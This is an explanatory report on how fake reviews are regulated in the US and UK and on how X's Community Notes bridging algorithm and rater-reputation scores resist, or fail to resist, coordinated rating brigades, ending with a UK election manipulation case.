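AI should also make fake reviews harder to recognize from their wording. In data from 2019 and 2020, when people still wrote most fake reviews, the text-based classifier in He and colleagues' network study already missed 44 percent of the products whose sellers bought reviews. AI-written text would not change which accounts had reviewed which products, so the network measures should lose less accuracy.

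### The American rule and the British ban

The Federal Trade Commission's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024), in effect since October 21, 2024, prohibits buying or selling fake reviews and paying for reviews on the condition that they be positive or negative. The ban on fake reviews covers reviews by people who don't exist, such as AI-generated ones, according to Kelley Drye's *FTC Finalizes Rule on “Fake Reviews”*. Paid reviewers on Amazon are real people who bought the product, so the ban on paying for positive reviews more obviously applies to them.

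The FTC can seek penalties of up to $51,744 per violation, according to Crowell & Moring's *Final Rule Announced*. If a fake review earns a seller $10 after costs, even a 1 in 5,000 chance of that penalty would wipe out the expected profit. That should deter US businesses, but it may not deter many of the sellers in the Facebook groups. He et al. found US trademark records for the sellers of about 70 percent of the products, and 84 percent of those were in China, where an American penalty is presumably harder to collect.

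Britain's ban on fake reviews took effect in April 2025 under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. It also covers paid reviews that don't clearly disclose the payment, and misleading practices such as hiding negative reviews. Mondaq's *CMA steps up enforcement on fake and misleading reviews* describes a duty on websites to take reasonable and proportionate steps to keep fake reviews off their platforms. The regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover without going to court.

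A duty on websites helps when sellers are hard to trace, because Amazon is much easier to find than a small exporter using a Facebook account. In 2025 Amazon and Google gave the CMA formal commitments to improve how they detect and remove fake reviews, although these followed investigations under the older law.

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) first checked more than 100 companies that publish reviews and sent advisory letters to 54. According to its *Fake and misleading reviews*, 90 percent made changes. On March 27, 2026, it opened investigations into five companies, the first formal fake-review cases under the new act. The case most like the Amazon trade involves Pasta Evangelists, a food company that may have offered customers discounts for five-star reviews on delivery apps without disclosing this. The others concern reviews by staff, unpublished one-star reviews and inflated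 star ratings. The CMA had reached no conclusions when it announced the cases.

By October 2026, the CMA had opened 20 investigations under its new powers (Cochrane, 2026, *Direct consumer enforcement*). Since April of that year, it had settled seven cases and imposed more than £11.8 million in fines. The CMA's cases also concern airlines, parking and other matters, so these figures are weak evidence of whether buying reviews has become riskier.

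### Good records for hire

Sellers in the Facebook groups recruited only people with a history of Amazon reviews. This is a problem for rater reputation, which mainly discounts new accounts. According to He and colleagues, websites are probably right to be more careful with new reviewers, but the researchers' network results suggest that some experienced reviewers post many fakes.

These reviewers can keep their accounts and trade each review for a free product. Manipulators could also buy aged accounts outright, and the dormant accounts that Meta found in Pakistan suggest that someone expected a market for them.

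Rater reputation can help set the price of a fake review. Suppose a new account costs $2 and counts for a tenth of a vote, while an established account counts for a full vote. A full vote then costs $20 in new accounts, so an attacker should be willing to pay up to $20 for one review from an established account. If the owner of an established account will write the review for $8, a full vote costs $8, no matter how little weight the system gives to new accounts.

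The price of a fake review also depends on how many an account can post before it loses its standing. If building a good record costs $100, that cost falls to $4 per review when the account posts 25 fake reviews. Looking for products that share reviewers helps limit this reuse, because each additional paid review links the account to another product that buys them.

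## How Community Notes scores agreement between opposed raters

Community Notes defends against brigading mainly through bridging, which relies on comparing how people rated a note with how the same people rated other notes. It has no equivalent to Amazon's check on whether a reviewer bought the product, because posts on X aren't purchased.

### From proposal to display

As in the Birdwatch pilot, contributors need a verified phone number and a clean record under X's rules. Their accounts must also have been active for at least six months. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025) reports that new contributors can only rate other people's notes until their "rating impact" reaches 5, when they can start writing their own. Rating impact goes up when their rating of a note matches the status it eventually receives, and down when it doesn't.

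Contributors can then write a note on any post. Most notes explain in a sentence or two why the post may be misleading and link to sources. Other users can request a note, and if a post gets enough requests, X notifies the contributors with the best writing records. AI accounts now write notes too, and R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* evaluates seven months of their work.

At first only contributors can see a note. They rate it "helpful," "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful," and the algorithm turns these ratings into a note score. The note's status stays at Needs More Ratings until it has at least five ratings and a score high enough for Helpful or low enough for Not Helpful.

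Once a note's score is high enough, X waits at least 30 minutes for more ratings before showing the note under the post. A separate model predicts whether the note would soon lose its Helpful status, using clues such as whether its ratings arrived in a burst, and can extend the wait by up to 180 minutes. The delay should help against a brigade that rates quickly, because other contributors get time to respond, but it also keeps accurate notes off posts while the posts spread. The note score still decides the final status. X locks that status after two weeks. Until then, a displayed note can still disappear if later ratings lower its score.

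X says its staff cannot edit notes, and Baxter and colleagues say staff have no button for promoting or demoting a particular note. If the system handles a note badly, staff have to change the system or switch it off. X publishes the code and, after 48 hours, the ratings, so outsiders can recalculate the scores.

Most notes never appear. By late January 2025, contributors had written 1.85 million notes and rated them 126.9 million times. *Gaming Consensus* reports that 7.9 percent of the notes had Helpful status, 4.0 percent had Not Helpful status, and 88.1 percent still needed more ratings. Almost 60 percent of all ratings were "helpful," but many notes attract few ratings, and the algorithm's standard is much harder to meet than a majority vote.

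### Why counting votes worked badly

Under the Birdwatch pilot's 84 percent rule, a few hostile raters could hide a popular note. Promoting a disputed note took more accounts but was still feasible. If ten raters had split evenly over a note, 22 new supporters would have raised its support to 84 percent.

The rule could also fail without an organized attack. Mohammadi and colleagues cite research showing that contributors tended to rate notes from their own political side as helpful and notes from the other side as unhelpful. Network studies found that contributors clustered into polarized groups. When people rate this way, a vote's result depends heavily on which side has more active raters that day.

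The algorithm that Wojcik and colleagues published in 2022 uses only the ratings to work out which raters usually disagree with each other. X therefore doesn't need to know each rater's politics, as it would if it weighted the two parties equally.

### The model

Community Notes ratings can be laid out in a table with a row for each rater and a column for each note. Almost all the cells are empty, because each person rates only a few notes. In the Birdwatch data, the average note had 10 ratings and the average rater had made 21. Matrix factorization fits a few numbers to each rater and each note so that, combined, they match the ratings in the filled cells as closely as possible. Film and shopping sites have long used it to predict what each customer will like, while Community Notes uses it to give each note one score that is the same for everyone.

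A "helpful" rating counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. For rater u and note n, the predicted rating is

r̂_un = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

- μ is the general tendency of all raters to call notes helpful.
- i_u is the rater's leniency, which is positive for people who like most notes and negative for people who are hard to please.
- f_u · f_n is the rater's viewpoint factor multiplied by the note's. It raises the prediction when the two have the same sign and lowers it when they have opposite signs.
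- i_n is the note score, the approval left after the other terms are accounted for.

Suppose the first three terms, μ, i_u and i_n, add up to 0.5 and the note's factor is 0.8. The model then predicts a rating of 0.9 from a rater whose factor is +0.5 and 0.1 from one whose factor is −0.5. For a rater at zero, the note's viewpoint has no effect, so the prediction is 0.5.

The algorithm learns the factors from the ratings, without labels marking raters or notes as left-wing or right-wing. If one group consistently approves notes that another group rejects, giving the two groups factors with opposite signs reduces the prediction errors. The resulting axis is the division that best accounts for the ratings as a whole. On X it typically corresponds to political orientation, but the plus and minus signs have no fixed meaning. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization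 for Community Notes*, point out that multiplying every factor by −1 would leave all the predictions unchanged.

To find the numbers, the algorithm minimizes

Σ (r_un − r̂_un)² + λ_i (i_u² + i_n² + μ²) + λ_f (f_u² + f_n²)

where the sum covers the ratings that people actually made. The first part is the squared difference between the real and the predicted rating. The rest is regularization, a penalty on large numbers that keeps the algorithm from drawing strong conclusions from a few ratings. Wojcik and colleagues set λ_i at 0.15 and λ_f at 0.03, so the penalty on the intercepts (μ, i_u and i_n) is five times as heavy as the penalty on the viewpoint factors. The algorithm starts from a guess and adjusts all the numbers in small steps, each of which lowers the total.

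There was little data for this in 2022. After leaving out notes with fewer than 5 ratings and raters with fewer than 10, the researchers had 7,088 notes, 3,261 raters and 124,241 ratings. The model estimates two numbers for each note, two for each rater, and μ, which makes 20,699 in total, or one for about every six ratings.

### Fitting a line to one note

Once the raters have their positions, the algorithm scores each note with a calculation that *Gaming Consensus* describes as fitting a straight line. Each rater is a point on a graph, with their viewpoint factor on the horizontal axis and their rating, minus μ and their leniency, on the vertical axis. The slope of the best-fitting line is the note's factor, f_n, and the line's height where the viewpoint factor is zero is the note score, i_n. The score therefore estimates how someone who leans neither way would rate the note, even if nobody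 like that has rated it.

This example with two notes ignores regularization and, for the moment, μ and leniency. Ninety raters at −0.5 all call Note A helpful, and ten raters at +0.5 all call it not helpful. Its average rating is 0.9, but its line runs from 1 at −0.5 down to 0 at +0.5, so the line's height at zero is only 0.5. On each side, 80 percent of raters call Note B helpful, so its line is flat, and both its average rating and its height at zero are 0.8.

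| Note | "Helpful" at −0.5 | "Helpful" at +0.5 | Average | Height at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| A, with 900 more supporters at −0.5 | 990 of 990 | 0 of 10 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| A, with 10 supporters at +0.5 | 90 of 90 | 10 of 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| B | 40 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The 900 extra supporters don't change Note A's score because the line already passes through the point where their ratings fall. When all the raters are at two positions equally far from zero, the line's height at zero is the average of the two sides' approval rates, however many people each side has. Each of Note A's ten critics therefore counts nine times as much as each of its original 90 supporters.

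Ten supporters on the other side achieve what 900 on the first side could not, so the obvious way to attack this algorithm is to fake agreement between the two sides.

Subtracting μ and the raters' leniency from each height gives the note's score. If μ and leniency add up to 0.3, Note A scores 0.2 and Note B scores 0.5. Community Notes requires a score of about 0.40 for Helpful status, so only Note B would appear.

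Raters' distance from zero also affects the score, so a note can do well with support from only one side if those supporters are near the middle. If Note A's supporters stood at −0.1 instead of −0.5, the line's height at zero would be 0.83, because they would be closer to the neutral rater whose opinion the line estimates.

### What regularization changes

Regularization makes it harder for a note with few ratings to reach the threshold. Goyal and colleagues show that, if the note's factor stays fixed, its score is the sum of the leftover ratings (what remains of each rating after subtracting μ, leniency and viewpoint) divided by the number of ratings plus a penalty. If the leftover ratings average 0.5 and the penalty is 3, the score is 0.31 with 5 ratings, 0.40 with 12 and 0.49 with 100.

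It also settles cases that fitting a line alone cannot. Suppose everyone who has rated a note so far stands at −0.5, and their ratings are all 0.5 after subtracting μ and leniency. Infinitely many lines fit these ratings perfectly, because they all pass through that single point. A flat line, with a score of 0.5 and a factor of 0, would mean that the note is simply good, while a steep one, with a score of 0 and a factor of −1, would mean that only this side likes it.

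The penalties determine which line the algorithm fits. The flat line has a penalty of 0.15 × 0.5², or 0.0375, and the steep one has a penalty of 0.03 × 1², or 0.03. A mixture of the two has the lowest penalty, about 0.017, with a score of about 0.22 and a factor of about −0.56. That score is well below the display threshold. If the two penalty weights were equal, the line with the lowest penalty would have a score of 0.40, and the note could appear without any ratings from the other side.

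Wojcik and colleagues penalized the intercepts more than the factors mainly because they preferred missing some good notes to showing bad ones. A bad note on display could damage the community and the company's reputation. With the heavier penalty on i_n, the algorithm attributes as much support as it can to viewpoint before it raises the note score.

As a second safeguard, a note must also have a factor between −0.5 and +0.5 to become Helpful. Suppose all raters at −0.5 like a note, 45 percent of raters at +0.5 do, and μ and leniency again add up to 0.3. Ignoring regularization, the note's score would be 0.425, enough for display, but its factor would be −0.55. The limit would block it because the two sides' opinions are too far apart.

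A note originally needed a score of −0.08 or less to be labeled Not Helpful, and notes in the wide range between the two thresholds were labeled Needs More Ratings. In February 2025, X added a more direct test that doesn't use the line. A note is now also Not Helpful if it has at least three raters on each side, neither side's average rating is above 0.4, and the mean of the two averages is 0.3 or less (X, 2025).

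When Wojcik and colleagues plotted every note by score and factor, the points formed a diamond. Notes with very high or very low scores had factors near zero, and strongly partisan notes had middling scores. Baxter and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm imposes part of this shape, and that different regularization might have produced a curved diamond or a star. The diamond therefore doesn't by itself show that partisan notes are rarely good.

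Regularization also pulls new raters' viewpoint factors toward zero, so the algorithm treats them as neutral until they have rated enough notes to show otherwise. Goyal and colleagues call this both a strength and a vulnerability. Without it, the positions of people with few ratings would be mostly noise. But a rater near zero looks neutral, and neutral raters affect the score most. If 100 accounts at zero rated Note A helpful, its height at zero would rise from 0.5 to 0.87.

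Wojcik and colleagues counted only people who had made at least ten ratings, which makes this harder but doesn't rule it out. Their algorithm also removes people whose ratings often differ from the outcome, then refits the model.

### One axis of disagreement

The model could give each person and note several viewpoint factors, but X uses only one. In 2022 this was mainly because there was so little data. Adding a second factor reduced the typical error on held-out ratings only slightly, from 0.076 to 0.073, and made the results harder to interpret and reproduce. Wojcik and colleagues expected to add more factors as the number of contributors grew.

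Contributors have since made more than 100 million ratings, but X still uses one dimension. *Gaming Consensus*, which members of X's team helped write, explains that additional dimensions might pick up differences in writing style, tone or humor. A note might then need approval from both people who like jokes and people who don't, which would not make it any more trustworthy. The paper argues that one dimension works in practice because it captures the main disagreement.

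Goyal and colleagues give two more reasons for using a single axis. The table is still extremely sparse, with a typical rater scoring under 1 percent of notes, so extra factors could fit noise and make the note scores less reliable. Politics is also often close to one-dimensional; in the US Congress, a single dimension accounts for over 83 percent of the variation in roll-call votes. That is decent support for using one axis in the US but weaker support elsewhere, and members of Congress have stronger reasons than social media users to vote with their party.

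Bridging on a single axis offers little protection when people divide along another axis. Suppose the 20 percent who rejected Note B all support the same country in a foreign war, and half are on the left and half on the right. On the single axis, the line is flat and the note appears to have broad support. If a second axis put this group at +0.5 and everyone else at −0.5, the line's height at zero would fall from 0.8 to 0.5. A brigade that recruited from both left and right because of a shared interest in the war could exploit this.

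X may reduce the problem by running the same algorithm separately on different slices of the ratings, including one for countries where Community Notes is well established, one for countries where it is newer, and several for particular topics. A model that uses only ratings on one topic should find the main disagreement within that topic, even if it differs from the usual left-right division. But each topic model has less data, and X found that these models performed best without the usual filter on raters, because the filter removed too many ratings.

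Baxter says the algorithm almost works better on polarizing topics. When everyone leans the same way on an issue, they may approve a poorly written or weakly sourced note, whereas opponents are more likely to look for faults. He gives the example of a note saying a video shows a bombing from two years ago instead of the current conflict. People who disagree about the conflict can often agree on that. The argument is plausible for claims that are easy to check, but less so when the evidence is in dispute.

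### The evidence from 2022

Wojcik and colleagues, then all at Twitter, tested the algorithm in surveys of Twitter users who were not part of Birdwatch. By that point, the pilot had produced 15,368 notes on 10,321 tweets. A small first wave of the survey ran in August 2021. A second wave of 7,387 people in December helped the team choose an algorithm, and a third of 15,935 people in April 2022 evaluated their choice.

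Some participants saw only a tweet, while others saw the same tweet with its note. Both groups said whether they agreed with a statement summarizing the tweet's main claim. A third group saw the tweet and the note and said whether the note was helpful.

The December survey used 38 notes, drawn from those that at least one of eight ranking algorithms had placed in its top fifth. Seeing one of these notes made people 22 percent less likely to agree with a misleading tweet. The reduction was also 22 percent for notes that met the old 84 percent rule, but it was 41 percent for notes chosen by matrix factorization.

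In April, with 46 new notes, notes chosen by the algorithm reduced agreement with the tweets by only about 26 percent. If 40 out of 100 people agreed with a tweet seen alone, about 30 would still have agreed after also seeing the note. The 26 percent figure is probably the better estimate of what the algorithm could achieve, because the researchers had used the December results to pick the best of several algorithms, and part of the winner's lead in such a comparison is usually luck. The April survey did not include notes chosen by the 84 percent rule, so it cannot show how much of the algorithm's advantage over that rule was real.

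Among people who saw one of the April notes, 44 percent strongly disagreed with the tweet's claim, compared with 29 percent of those who saw no note. People who saw a note were also 36 percent less likely to answer that they weren't sure. The effect on agreement did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans.

However, the notes had no significant effect on how accurate people rated the tweet overall. Wojcik and colleagues suspect that many readers accept that a specific claim is wrong but still feel that the tweet expresses a larger truth. The notes may therefore correct factual errors without changing people's opinion of the tweet much.

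The best evidence for bridging itself is how Democrats and Republicans judged the notes. In December, notes chosen by matrix factorization did about 3 percentage points better than the baselines among Democrats and about 10 points better among Republicans. We would expect this pattern if the old rule had mostly favored notes that appealed to one side. A gap remained in April, when nearly 80 percent of Democrats but only about half of Republicans found the selected notes helpful.

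The researchers also ran an experiment on Twitter, showing notes to some randomly chosen users and hiding them from others. Users who could see the notes were 25 to 34 percent less likely to like or retweet the posts they were attached to. This is probably an underestimate, because delays in the data made it hard to identify exactly who had seen a note. But the experiment compared notes with no notes, so it cannot show whether bridging chose better notes than a vote count would have.

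Neither the surveys nor the experiment tested an attack, and Wojcik and colleagues left a proper analysis of manipulation for later work. Their results support using the algorithm to choose informative notes with broad appeal, but they are much weaker evidence that it can withstand brigading.

### Meta, TikTok and YouTube

In January 2025, Meta ended its partnership with professional fact-checkers in the US and adopted a Community Notes model, Columbia Journalism Review reported. According to Meta's *Community Notes*, updated in September 2026, the feature is fully running on Facebook, Instagram and Threads in the US. Meta is also testing it in 16 Latin American countries, where it will keep its fact-checkers until it is confident notes work well.

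Meta's version is close to X's. It publishes a note only if people who have disagreed in the past agree that it is helpful, and it locks the note's status after two weeks. Contributors can choose only "helpful" or "not helpful," cannot change a rating, and must rate ten notes before their ratings count. This minimum should help with the problem of new accounts that look neutral, although an attacker could easily rate ten notes.

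Meta has disclosed that its algorithm uses matrix factorization, but it says it is still working out how best to share information about the system's performance. On X, anyone can download the ratings and rerun the calculation to see why a note did or didn't appear. Meta asked the Oversight Board, which it set up to review its moderation decisions, which factors should lead it to leave a country out of the planned expansion. The board gave conditional recommendations, saying it could not settle the question without sufficient testing and detailed data on how the algorithm works in real situations.

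TikTok, which calls its version Footnotes, and YouTube have also adopted similar systems. *Gaming Consensus* describes them as built around the same bridging idea, but it identifies only X and Meta as having published their fact-checking algorithms. Without the other algorithms, outsiders cannot tell whether TikTok and YouTube use a single axis, how they place new raters, or how much one-sided support a note can gain before it appears.

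## How Community Notes weighs a rater's track record

Besides bridging, Community Notes uses rater reputation both to determine who may write notes and to determine whose ratings count toward a note's final status.

### Earning the right to write

In September 2022, Twitter began requiring contributors to have five points of Rating Impact before they could write notes, and new contributors started from zero. According to the rule that Social Media Today quotes, a rating raises the score only if the contributor made it before the note had a status.

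At first only newcomers had to meet this requirement. BGR's *Twitter's Community Notes Feature Is Getting More Restrictive* reported that Twitter later extended it to everyone, saying it had greatly improved the average note. Contributors who had already earned at least one point for their writing could continue.

X locks a person's ability to write notes when at least three of their five latest notes end up Not Helpful (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, *Auditing the Auditors*, 2026). To regain it, the person must raise their Rating Impact by five points, according to Community Notes' published scoring code.

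These measures do little against a brigade that only votes, because its members never need to write a note and Rating Impact doesn't change how much a vote counts.

### The rater helpfulness score

A different number decides whether a vote counts. Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*, in the version from September 2024, defines it as

rater helpfulness = (s − 10h) / t

- t is the number of valid ratings the person has made.
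- s is the number of those that matched the note's final status.
- h is the number of notes the person rated helpful even though they scored extremely high for harassment or abuse. X calculates the harassment score with a separate matrix factorization, similar to the main one.

A rating is valid if the person made it within 48 hours of the note's creation and before the note first became Helpful or Not Helpful. The note must also end up with one of those two statuses, since otherwise there is nothing to compare the rating with.

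Ratings made after a note's status is visible don't count toward a rater's record. Otherwise, someone could build a nearly perfect record in a day by copying the statuses of a thousand old notes. Ratings also stop counting after 48 hours, because X then publishes all the ratings and anyone can calculate a note's likely status. If a note switches between Helpful and Not Helpful, ratings made before the latest switch count. This seems harmless, because anyone who copied the earlier status would now be wrong.

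Validity matters only for the rater's own score. A late rating has the same effect on the note as an early one.

The September 2024 documentation sets the cutoff at 0.66. A rater with 20 valid ratings, 14 of which matched the outcome, scores 14/20, or 0.70, so the rater's ratings count. If one of the six misses was a "helpful" rating on a harassing note, the score falls to (14 − 10)/20, or 0.20, and the algorithm drops all of the rater's ratings. Recovering would take 28 matching ratings in a row.

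| Valid ratings | Matches | Harassing notes rated helpful | Score | Do the ratings count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 0 | 0.70 | Yes |
| 20 | 14 | 1 | 0.20 | No |
| 200 | 140 | 1 | 0.65 | No |
| 300 | 210 | 1 | 0.67 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | Yes, after ten ratings in total |

The scoring code that Community Notes was using in August 2025 has the same formula, but the cutoff is a setting that X can change. The penalty is at least ten and grows with the note's harassment score, so a note whose score is 50 percent above the qualifying level carries a penalty of 15.

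The 0.66 cutoff is less demanding than it looks. Of the notes with a Helpful or Not Helpful status in late January 2025, about 66.4 percent were Helpful, so someone who called every note helpful would have matched just enough outcomes to pass. (This is a rough figure, since people don't choose notes at random, and the harassment penalty would eventually catch many who approve everything.)

### The second scoring round

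The algorithm scores raters using note statuses, which depend on ratings, so it works in two rounds. It first fits the bridging model to the ratings from everyone who meets the ten-rating minimum. It then uses the resulting statuses to calculate each rater's helpfulness score, removes raters whose scores are too low, and fits the model again to the remaining ratings.

This step is a filter, although the documentation refers to giving more weight to good contributors. A rater at 0.67 has a full vote in the second round, while a rater at 0.65 has none.

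People who write notes also have to pass two tests as authors, which cover only their notes with at least five ratings. Those notes must have an average score of at least 0.05, and at least five must have become Helpful for each one that became Not Helpful. Deleted notes still count, so authors can't pass by deleting the ones that did badly.

The second test is strict enough that an author whose notes did as well as the average in January 2025 would fail it, since only about twice as many notes were Helpful as Not Helpful. Yet according to Community Notes, the test removes only a small percentage of raters, perhaps because most people write few notes or none.

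Because Community Notes weighs a rater's track record, a brigade that gets an accurate note labeled Not Helpful may also cause the note's author to lose their vote on every other note.

### Judging raters by what other raters decided

Nobody outside the system checks whether a note was right. All these scores measure agreement with outcomes that the raters themselves produced, which *Community Notes by X*, a forum post explaining the algorithm, calls the algorithm's weirdest part.

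Suppose a doctor rates 20 medical notes and matches the outcome on 12. The other eight cite real studies but misread them, and the doctor is the only rater who notices. The doctor's score is 0.60, so the algorithm ignores all 20 ratings, including those on the notes where the doctor's knowledge might have helped most. Someone who knew no medicine but was good at guessing how others would rate would still have their ratings counted.

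Bridging makes this problem smaller than it would be under majority rule. Notes that split the two sides usually stay at Needs More Ratings, so voting with the minority on them doesn't hurt a rater's track record. Raters are at risk when they reject notes that both sides like or defend notes that both sides dislike.

Alimohammadi and colleagues looked for signs that contributors conform under this pressure. They used public ratings from June 2022 through May 2023, before and after Twitter introduced Rating Impact, and refitted the algorithm week by week to estimate each contributor's viewpoint factor.

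The share of raters on the smaller side fell from 41.6 to 36.2 percent, and that side moved closer to the center on average. For 1,202 people who were active both before and after October 1, 2022, the researchers compared their ratings with how well each note fitted the rater's viewpoint. The correlation fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

Contributors also seemed to turn away from controversial topics. The share of tweets whose first note became Helpful rose from 6 to 20 percent on noncontroversial topics, but only from 6 to 13 percent on controversial ones. Both rose partly because Twitter relaxed its standard for Helpful at about that time. Among raters on the smaller side, the proportion of ratings that went to controversial notes fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters.

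This is suggestive, but there are other explanations. Viewpoints would also have predicted ratings less well if people had become less partisan, which Twitter would have considered a success. The natural experiment is also weaker because Twitter started showing notes to all US users in October 2022, and Elon Musk bought the company that month. The researchers found that existing contributors moved further toward the majority than newcomers did, even though the new writing requirement at first applied only to newcomers.

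The study is also mostly about who is allowed to write notes. The score used to exclude people's votes seems to be older than Rating Impact, because its rules already distinguish between notes from before and after May 18, 2022.

The theoretical argument is cleaner. In their model, a contributor's rating is a compromise:

rating = ρ × own view + (1 − ρ) × expected outcome

The researchers assume that ρ, which is between 0 and 1, is lower on controversial notes. A contributor with a ρ of 0.5 who privately gives a note 0.2 but expects the outcome to be 0.9 reports 0.55. They prove that the estimated note scores approach the true ones as the data grow if everyone reports honestly, but that if people conform, at least some scores stay wrong no matter how many ratings come in.

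Conformity matters for bridging because it can look like agreement between the two sides. If six of Note A's ten critics in the earlier example approved it because they expected it to win, the line's height at zero would rise from 0.50 to 0.80 without any attack. That is the same height as for Note B, which both sides liked.

### Weighting raters by how predictable they are

Alimohammadi and colleagues propose weighting raters by stability instead of agreement. Their method fits the usual model and records each residual, the difference between the actual and predicted ratings. It then averages each rater's squared residuals and fits the model again, weighting each rater by the inverse of that average.

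If one person's ratings typically miss the prediction by 0.2 and another's by 0.4, their average squared errors are 0.04 and 0.16. The weights are the inverses, 25 and 6.25, so the first person counts four times as much. A person who reliably votes with the minority can keep a high weight, because the model predicts those votes from its estimate of their viewpoint.

The researchers tested this on Community Notes ratings from July 2023 to June 2024, after initializing the model with the previous six months of ratings. Each week they predicted the next week's ratings. Compared with the ordinary model, the mean error was 5.73 percent lower and the median error 27.99 percent lower. The gap between these figures suggests that the method mostly improves predictions that were already fairly good and reduces large errors less.

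It answers only part of the objection. It protects dissent that follows the main line of disagreement, but the doctor's dissent doesn't. Both sides liked the eight misread notes, so the model would predict that the doctor would like them too, and each rejection would add a large residual. The doctor's ratings would lose most of their weight instead of all of it.

Rewarding predictability could also help brigades, because an account that follows a script can be extremely predictable. If it typically missed by only 0.02, its weight would be 2,500, a hundred times that of the careful person above, so X would at least need to cap the weights.

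The researchers also prove that their weights give the most precise note scores of any weights of this kind, but only if contributors report their real opinions. They leave open whether the new rule would make contributors more honest, calling that "a separate behavioral question." They measured how well the method predicts ratings, which doesn't show that it picks better notes.

### Building a reputation in order to spend it

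On Community Notes, attackers can quickly build a good record to use against one target, even if they don't buy accounts that already have one. Ten ratings are enough, provided that at least one was valid and matched the outcome. A longer record makes a sustained campaign possible. After 100 correct valid ratings, a person can make 51 wrong ones before their score drops below 0.66.

Even that overstates the penalty, because many hostile ratings don't lower a rater's score. If a brigade votes against an accurate note and the note stays at Needs More Ratings, the note remains hidden, the votes never become valid, and nobody's score changes. If the brigade gets the note labeled Not Helpful, its early votes count as correct. Its members lose reputation only if the note becomes Helpful anyway. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) uses simulated ratings to examine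 how many bad raters it takes to hide a note.

The Influence Limiter, a much older design, penalizes attackers for each harmful rating. Resnick and Sami introduced the algorithm in 2007 for systems that predict what a user will like, and they summarize it in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*. It processes ratings in order and records how much each one changed the prediction. When the user later rates the item, the algorithm checks whether each change made the prediction better or worse.

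Each rater can do only a limited amount of damage to the system's predictions. The limit starts at c/n, where n is the number of fake accounts the system should withstand and c is the most damage those accounts should be able to do in total. The limit rises when the rater improves a prediction and falls when they make one worse. The algorithm shrinks the effect of each new rating so that, even if the rating is wrong, the damage can't exceed the rater's current limit.

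In a simplified example, predictions run from 0 to 1 and start at 0.5, and the error is the distance between the prediction and the user's rating. With c = 1 and n = 100, a newcomer's allowance is 0.01, so their first rating can raise the prediction only to 0.51. If the user likes the item, the error shrinks by 0.01 and the allowance doubles to 0.02. After six correct ratings, the allowance is 0.64, which is enough to move a prediction from 0.5 to 1.

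Attackers can still build up an allowance and use it to damage the target, but only after improving other predictions by almost as much. A hundred accounts can't do more than c in net damage, however many ratings they make. Rating honestly is also the best way to maximize influence.

The Influence Limiter treats dissent much better than Community Notes does. A rater who repeats the current prediction doesn't change it and so gains no reputation, while one who is right when the prediction was wrong gains a lot. On Community Notes, raters get the same credit for matching an obvious outcome as for spotting a surprising one. But the Influence Limiter's method works only because the user eventually gives their own verdict. Community Notes has no such user, so it would first need someone whose judgment of a note doesn't depend on the raters.

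Net damage is also an imperfect measure, because an attacker can build up an allowance on 50 items that hardly anyone looks at and use it on one that matters. Resnick and Sami limit the total damage instead of the damage to any single item because this lets them give good raters more influence over time. Their algorithm also counts only the immediate change in a prediction, so it misses attacks in which ratings do little harm at first but distort the calculation later.

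### What caution costs honest raters

The allowance also limits honest newcomers, whose first ratings barely count. In the example, they need six correct ratings to reach full influence. If the system had to withstand a million fake accounts instead of a hundred, the starting allowance would be one millionth and newcomers would need 19 correct ratings. The allowance doubles with each correct rating, so withstanding ten thousand times as many fake accounts takes 13 more ratings per person.

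In *The information cost of manipulation-resistance in recommender systems*, Resnick and Sami (2008) prove that any system that limits n fake accounts to total damage of c must, in the worst case, discard an amount of information from each honest rater that grows with log(n/c). The Influence Limiter discards at most a constant multiple of that amount, so a better algorithm could reduce the loss only by a constant factor.

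The proof uses attackers who rate at random. For the first few ratings, a lucky guesser looks the same as an expert, so a system that ignores the guesser must also ignore the expert. If the number of fake accounts is unlimited, the system has to ignore everyone forever.

This is a good argument for basic checks at sign-up. X's phone requirement limits how many accounts an attacker can afford, though it doesn't show who is honest. No reputation system can be both safe and useful without such a limit.

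### Bridging and reputation without each other

Without bridging, a reputation system can let a small majority exclude everyone who disagrees with it. Suppose a site decides notes by majority vote and has 60 raters in one camp and 40 in the other. Of 20 notes, ten split the camps completely and everyone agrees on the other ten. The larger camp wins every split, so its members match all 20 outcomes. Members of the smaller camp match ten, for a score of 0.50, so a cutoff of 0.66 removes all of them and leaves only the larger camp to vote on later notes.

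With bridging, the ten split notes stay at Needs More Ratings and don't count toward anyone's score. Members of both camps give ratings that match the final status of the other ten notes, so nobody loses their vote. Because of bridging, neither side alone can set the standard for the reputation score, which is probably the best reply to the charge that the system only rewards following the majority.

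Bridging without reputation handles accounts that rate at random poorly. Random ratings leave an account near the middle of the viewpoint axis, like the 100 neutral accounts that lifted Note A in the earlier example. If those accounts had met the ten-rating minimum by clicking at random, they would have matched only about half of the outcomes, and the second round would have removed most of them.

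The same accounts would pass the track-record check if they had rated ten ordinary notes sensibly. Their estimated viewpoints could still be close to zero, because ratings of notes that both sides like reveal little about a rater's viewpoint. The outcomes of these notes are also the easiest to predict, so an attacker who rates only them gets a good record and a neutral position from the same few ratings.

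## Small groups that hide accurate notes

During the 2024 UK election, five accounts on X worked together to get Community Notes removed from Conservative Party posts, according to an analysis by Indicator, a news site that covers online deception. This may be the first documented case of systematic political manipulation of Community Notes. The group only had to vote against notes it disliked and didn't need to make any note appear.

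### Five accounts in the UK election

The accounts targeted 84 posts by Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and by other accounts tied to the party and its candidates. They voted against 97 percent of the corrective notes on those posts. They also wrote "No Note Needed" notes, which contributors use to argue that a post isn't misleading.

The signs of coordination are the shared targets, the nearly uniform votes, and the identical text in some of the group's notes. Two of the accounts were also active almost exclusively during the election. The identical text is probably the best evidence, because five Conservative supporters who had never met could easily vote against the same notes but would be less likely to write the same sentences unless they copied each other.

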